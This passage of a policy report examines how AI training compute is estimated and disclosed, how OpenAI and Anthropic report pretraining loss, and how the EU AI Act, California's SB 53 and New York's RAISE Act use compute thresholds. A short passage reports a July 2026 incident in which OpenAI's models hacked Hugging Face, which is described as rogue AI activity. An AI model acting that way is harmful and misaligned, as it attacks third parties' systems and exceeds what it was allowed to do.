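The first and last estimates are each wrong by a factor of three, the margin Epoch AI allows for its most confident grade. One estimate leads to a forecast of very fast progress without more chips, and the other to a forecast of almost no progress without them.

The split matters because chips, electricity and money limit compute, while better methods depend on research, and AI systems do a growing share of that research. McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms and thinks progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow. His disclosure partly supports the first claim, since some models advanced the frontier with less than 1e26 FLOP. But it gives only an upper limit for most of one year's models and no figures for the year before, which is not enough to calculate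 how fast compute grew or methods improved.

Even with exact compute figures, forecasting would be complicated because some methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 1e20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 1e25. To predict progress with fixed compute, a company would have to test its new methods at the old scale. In his earlier example, doing so gives a gain of 2.5 instead of 3.3. Davidson wants companies to publish such comparisons, and only they can make them at the scale of their own models.

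Outsiders can run similar experiments on a small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models using combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared the models' benchmark scores. Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may therefore be progress in data, which leading developers also keep secret. However, the experiments went up to only 1e19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of 1e26, and could not include the developers' private methods and data.

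Companies also use compute for experiments that never become part of a released model. The research organisation METR estimated that AI accounts for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share falls below 50% after allowing for growth in the compute available for experiments. He uses a model in which research output is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so extra researchers, human or AI, achieve much less without extra chips. Anthropic could therefore keep most of its training runs below 1e26 FLOP and still depend on rapid growth in compute.

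### Forecasts of the number of models above 1e26 FLOP

Epoch AI has forecast roughly 30 models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's data, some of which are estimates.

McCandlish's statement suggests that these forecasts are somewhat high, because any Claude model that forecasters wrongly placed above 1e26 should not be counted. He named no models, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how many there are.

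The effect on the forecasts depends on how many models the error affects. If compute grows fourfold each year and outsiders overestimate every model's compute by a factor of four, the number of models forecast for a given date will be reached a year late. If they overestimate only Anthropic's models, the delay will be much shorter. An overestimate that has grown over time would distort the forecasts more, because it would make the growth rate look too high. That could have happened if estimates became less accurate as companies disclosed less.

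Models with no compute estimate have the opposite effect, because they are missing from any count. Epoch AI's database could show fewer than 30 models above 1e26 FLOP in January 2027 because the forecast was too high, or because the database lacks estimates for some models above that threshold. Even an accurate count would now be a poor guide to the number of highly capable models, since it would exclude some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier.

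### Pretraining loss

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published a different measure of their progress. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

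OpenAI released the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fits two straight lines to the losses, which meet in February 2026. Before then, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the annual fall in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is roughly 4 to 10, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

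The ratio is high partly because the earlier decline was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. He also notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period and may not have corrected for the change. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

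On LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, OpenAI solved the problem, then applied two years of accumulated research together with much more compute. If so, part of the recent fall in loss is a one-off and is weak evidence of how fast loss will fall in 2027. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham also discuss what additional data would help to interpret the curve. Knowing the training compute of each of the 13 models would directly test gw's explanation by showing how much of the improvement came from larger runs. The loss curve alone cannot show this, since both more compute and better methods lower the loss.

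Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Two indices that combine many benchmarks, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no acceleration matching the break in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem, a skill that can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. Techkoll describes this as a hypothesis from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

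Anthropic released its own curve on the day of McCandlish's statement. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies use loss to set common limits on AI progress. Loss has an advantage over compute for this purpose because it also reflects better pretraining methods. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

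Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different data, so METR warns against comparing the values directly. Compute totals would be easier to compare if both companies explained what they had counted.

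## Laws that depend on training compute, and who gets to see the figures

Of the three main laws with a training-compute threshold, only the EU AI Act requires developers to report a model's training compute to a regulator, and none requires them to publish it. Outsiders who want to know which models a law covers have to use estimates, which are often too rough to show whether a model is above the threshold.

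### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers mostly want these rules to cover the most capable models and leave small companies alone. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) gives both aims in its findings. Nobody can measure a model's capability, the obvious test, before the model exists, but a developer can calculate training compute before a large training run. It has to plan the model's size, data and chips by then anyway, and the calculation takes almost no work.

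Training cost also rises with compute. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4e18 FLOP an hour, so 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million, which few start-ups or universities can afford. Reaching a threshold of 1e25 FLOP would cost about $14 million.

The American figure of 1e26 comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above that size to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and states have since used the same number in their own laws.

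### What the three laws require

#### The EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as parameter count, dataset size and number of users.

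The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 define training compute as a cumulative total that includes pretraining, later stages such as reinforcement learning, and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Developers can use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%.

Most developers of general-purpose models, including those below 1e25 FLOP, must also document their parameters, training data and compute, though the Act exempts many open-source models below that threshold. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a standard form for this documentation that shows who may receive each item. Regulators can request the compute figure and must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive a range for its size but no compute figure. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing what they enter.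 Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but both must still meet the Act's documentation requirements.

The public gets a summary of the training data. The Commission's template for this summary has three size bands for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and Llama 2's 2 trillion would both fall in the middle band, while 15 trillion and 100 trillion would both fall in the top band.

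For an open-weight model, even a band this wide can be useful. If Meta had disclosed only that Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, anyone could have multiplied 6 by 405 billion parameters by 10 trillion tokens to get a minimum of 2.4e25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model whose parameter count is secret.

#### California's SB 53

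SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations. According to the definition reproduced by the California Department of Technology, that total includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, and a "large" one if its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, also exceeds $500 million.

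Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the California State Assembly describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. Brookings's list of the report's contents includes capabilities, supported languages, intended uses and the results of risk assessments, but not compute, parameter count or dataset size. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

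California's SB 53 also created a confidential channel to the state, through which large developers submit summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The law does not require them to report their training compute through it.

A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data, including the number of data points, which they can give as a general range.

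#### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to SB 53. It also uses a threshold of 1e26 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report safety incidents. Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

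| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1e25 FLOP | 1e26 FLOP | 1e26 FLOP |
| Compute | regulators, in confidence | no disclosure duty | no disclosure duty |
| Parameters | regulators; a range for companies building on the model | no disclosure duty | no disclosure duty |
| Dataset size | regulators; broad bands for the public | none in SB 53; public under AB 2013, possibly as a range | no disclosure duty |

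### What a tenfold error does to legal coverage

Suppose outsiders estimate that a developer trained a closed model with 1e26 FLOP, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1e25 to 1e27 FLOP. The model is probably above the EU threshold, but it is about as likely to fall under the American laws as not.

Epoch AI's "likely" grade has a margin of this size, with a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chances of coverage are as follows:

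| Estimated compute | Chance of exceeding 1e25 | Chance of exceeding 1e26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | 50% | 5% |
| 3e25 FLOP | 78% | 20% |
| 1e26 FLOP | 95% | 50% |
| 3e26 FLOP | 99% | 78% |
| 1e27 FLOP | more than 99% | 95% |

Outsiders would need to estimate a model's training compute at 1e27 operations or more to be 95% confident that SB 53 covers it, and at 1e25 or less to be equally confident that it doesn't. Many leading models probably fall between those two figures.

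A revised estimate of training compute can easily move a model across a legal threshold. Nesov's earlier estimate for Anthropic's Opus models put them above the American threshold and his revised estimate put them below it, though both were well above the EU's.

In the EU, a developer that follows the law tells the Commission which of its models are covered, even if it keeps this secret from the public. California doesn't require this, so the state may have to guess, as the public does. If a company decided that its model had used 9e25 FLOP and published no transparency report, the attorney general would probably need the company's internal records to check.

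SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, but a company can voluntarily publish one for a model below that threshold, so a report doesn't establish that a model is above it. Knowing that the law covers a particular company doesn't help much either, because one model above the threshold is enough to make its developer a frontier developer.

### Anthropic's proposal to start at 1e25

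McCandlish said that most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 1e26 FLOP. This is a more basic problem for the American laws, because a threshold of 1e26 would miss some of the most capable models even if regulators knew exactly how much compute each one used. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 1e26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 1e25 for large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, not only the size of single training runs.

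The proposal would lower the American threshold to match the EU's. Estimation errors would also matter less for the largest models, since a model estimated at 1e26 FLOP has a 95% chance of exceeding 1e25. The added burden on Anthropic would probably be modest, because it already has to meet the EU's stricter duties for models above 1e25. Small companies would stay exempt as long as the revenue test remained.

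A lower threshold would still become outdated eventually. If better methods cut the training compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, one that takes 1e26 FLOP today would take 1e25 in about two years.

McCandlish cited a July 2026 security incident as evidence that the current threshold is too high. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold had left the incident outside the rules. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack.

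That could mean something other than compute. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, bodily injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, so a hack that injured nobody could fall outside it regardless of the model's training compute. If that was the reason, lowering the threshold to 1e25 would not have changed the outcome.

#### California's reviews

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which set the threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result.

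Compute does well on the first two criteria and badly on the third. The department could recommend a definition that is easier for outsiders to check, such as one based on a company's revenue, but that would give less information about any particular model. The department could also keep the compute-based definition and recommend that developers report their compute.

A second review, which Governor Newsom ordered in September 2026, goes much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report, which the state's Government Operations Agency wrote after consulting four outside experts. The agency recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends giving the state powers to shut down dangerous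 models in an emergency and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. If the baseline standards applied to every company, less would depend on whether a model's training compute had crossed 1e26 operations.

Most of these recommendations would need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

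### Should companies have to publish their compute?

In their article for Our World in Data, Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina argue that AI companies should publish their training compute. Companies already track it, so they could publish it immediately without building a reporting system. The three also point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has promised to be "extremely transparent" and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the public deserves to know what is going on.

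Their main reason is forecasting. Better methods don't require new chip factories or power plants, so they could bring fast progress that leaves governments little time to react. Without the companies' figures, the public can't tell how much of the progress comes from better methods.

Companies object mainly that publishing the figures would help their competitors, a concern that Google and Anthropic have both cited. A legal requirement would reduce this problem because each company would also learn about the others, whereas a company that publishes alone learns nothing in return. Developers outside the law's reach would still gain. Lawmakers could limit the harm to companies by letting them publish a year late or round to one significant figure, although methods are changing so quickly that a year's delay would make the figures much less useful to forecasters.

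Companies also count compute differently. Suppose a developer uses 8e25 FLOP for pretraining and 1e25 for reinforcement learning, and spends another 3e25 running a larger model to generate training data. The total is 1.2e26 under the EU's guidelines. California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so the developer could plausibly report 9e25 there and stay below the threshold. Distillation raises the same problem. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed it by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

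This is a weak argument for withholding the figures altogether, though it is a good reason not to publish only a total. Developers could give separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and readers could add up the ones they need.

Critics can also argue that compute matters less now that better methods produce so much of the progress. This weakens the case for using compute as a legal threshold but arguably strengthens the case for publishing it. Bachler and his co-authors want governments to know if models keep improving while their training compute stays flat, and the public can find that out only if companies publish their compute.

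### Lessons from data disclosure

California and the EU already require public documentation of training data, and some researchers doubt that it does much good. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe three common fallacies in such rules, by analogy with nutrition labels on food:

- The required disclosures often don't serve the stated goal (the specification gap).
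- Nobody can make sure that the disclosures are accurate (the enforcement gap).
- Accurate disclosures may still fail to change what developers do or what the public understands (the impact gap).

Privacy is an example of the specification gap. Current rules require developers to state whether their training data include personal information, but someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their own blog needs a way to search the data. Shen and colleagues call this membership access and distinguish it from general documentation and from access to some or all of the dataset. They also explain that documentation is hard to check because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so testing the finished model may not reveal what it was trained on.

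In the paper, Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and their eight co-authors want lawmakers to decide what a disclosure is for before choosing what to require. They are not arguing against transparency in general, since Bommasani and Klyman also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

Disclosing total training compute would be more useful than the EU's public bands for dataset size. Forecasters need to know how fast training compute is growing, and they could calculate this directly from published totals. The bands are too wide for estimating the compute of closed models, and authors can't use them to find out whether a developer used their work.

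Enforcement would be difficult for compute too, since nobody can work out a model's training compute from its answers. But large training runs leave records of chip use, electricity and cloud payments, which an auditor could compare with the reported total. Few consumers would choose a chatbot based on its training compute. The main users of the figures would be forecasters and regulators, who have the expertise to interpret them.

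### Confidential reports, outside evaluators and compute allocation

Governments can also require developers to report the figures confidentially, as the EU does. California could do the same with few changes, since it already receives confidential risk summaries from large developers. The regulator would then know which models the law covers and could publish their names without their training compute. The EU AI Act already requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A list of names would be of little use to forecasters, but a regulator could also publish the average growth rate of training compute across several companies.

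Confidential reports still need checking. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes a law under which government trusts companies to manage their own risks but has the power to verify their claims. Outside evaluators could do some of the checking. California recently passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. An evaluator with access to training records could confirm whether a model's training compute exceeded 1e26 FLOP without revealing the total. The public would have to trust the evaluator, which is easier if the developer can't choose a lenient one.

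In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing measures of the pace of AI development. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the measures cover how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic argued that compute is among the easiest inputs to AI research to verify and so could be important in any agreement to slow development.

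| What becomes available | Which models does a law cover? | How much progress comes from compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals for each model | clear, if developers follow the law's counting rules | much easier to estimate, given several years of figures |
| Confidential reports | clear to the regulator; public only if it names the models | unclear, unless the regulator publishes growth rates |
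| Evaluators' confirmations | clear, if evaluators publish the result | unclear |
| Company-wide compute allocation | unclear | partly clear, since it can show a shift towards research |

A breakdown of how a company uses its compute can show whether it is moving chips from serving customers to research, which compute totals for individual models wouldn't show. But the breakdown doesn't reveal how much compute went into a particular model. If a company used 20% of its compute for training, outsiders would also need to know its total compute and how it divided that 20% among its models.

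Outsiders are already estimating the first of these. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI each use for research and for running models. Combining such an estimate with a company's published allocation would give a rough ceiling on its training compute for the year, but dividing that ceiling among individual models would still take guesswork.
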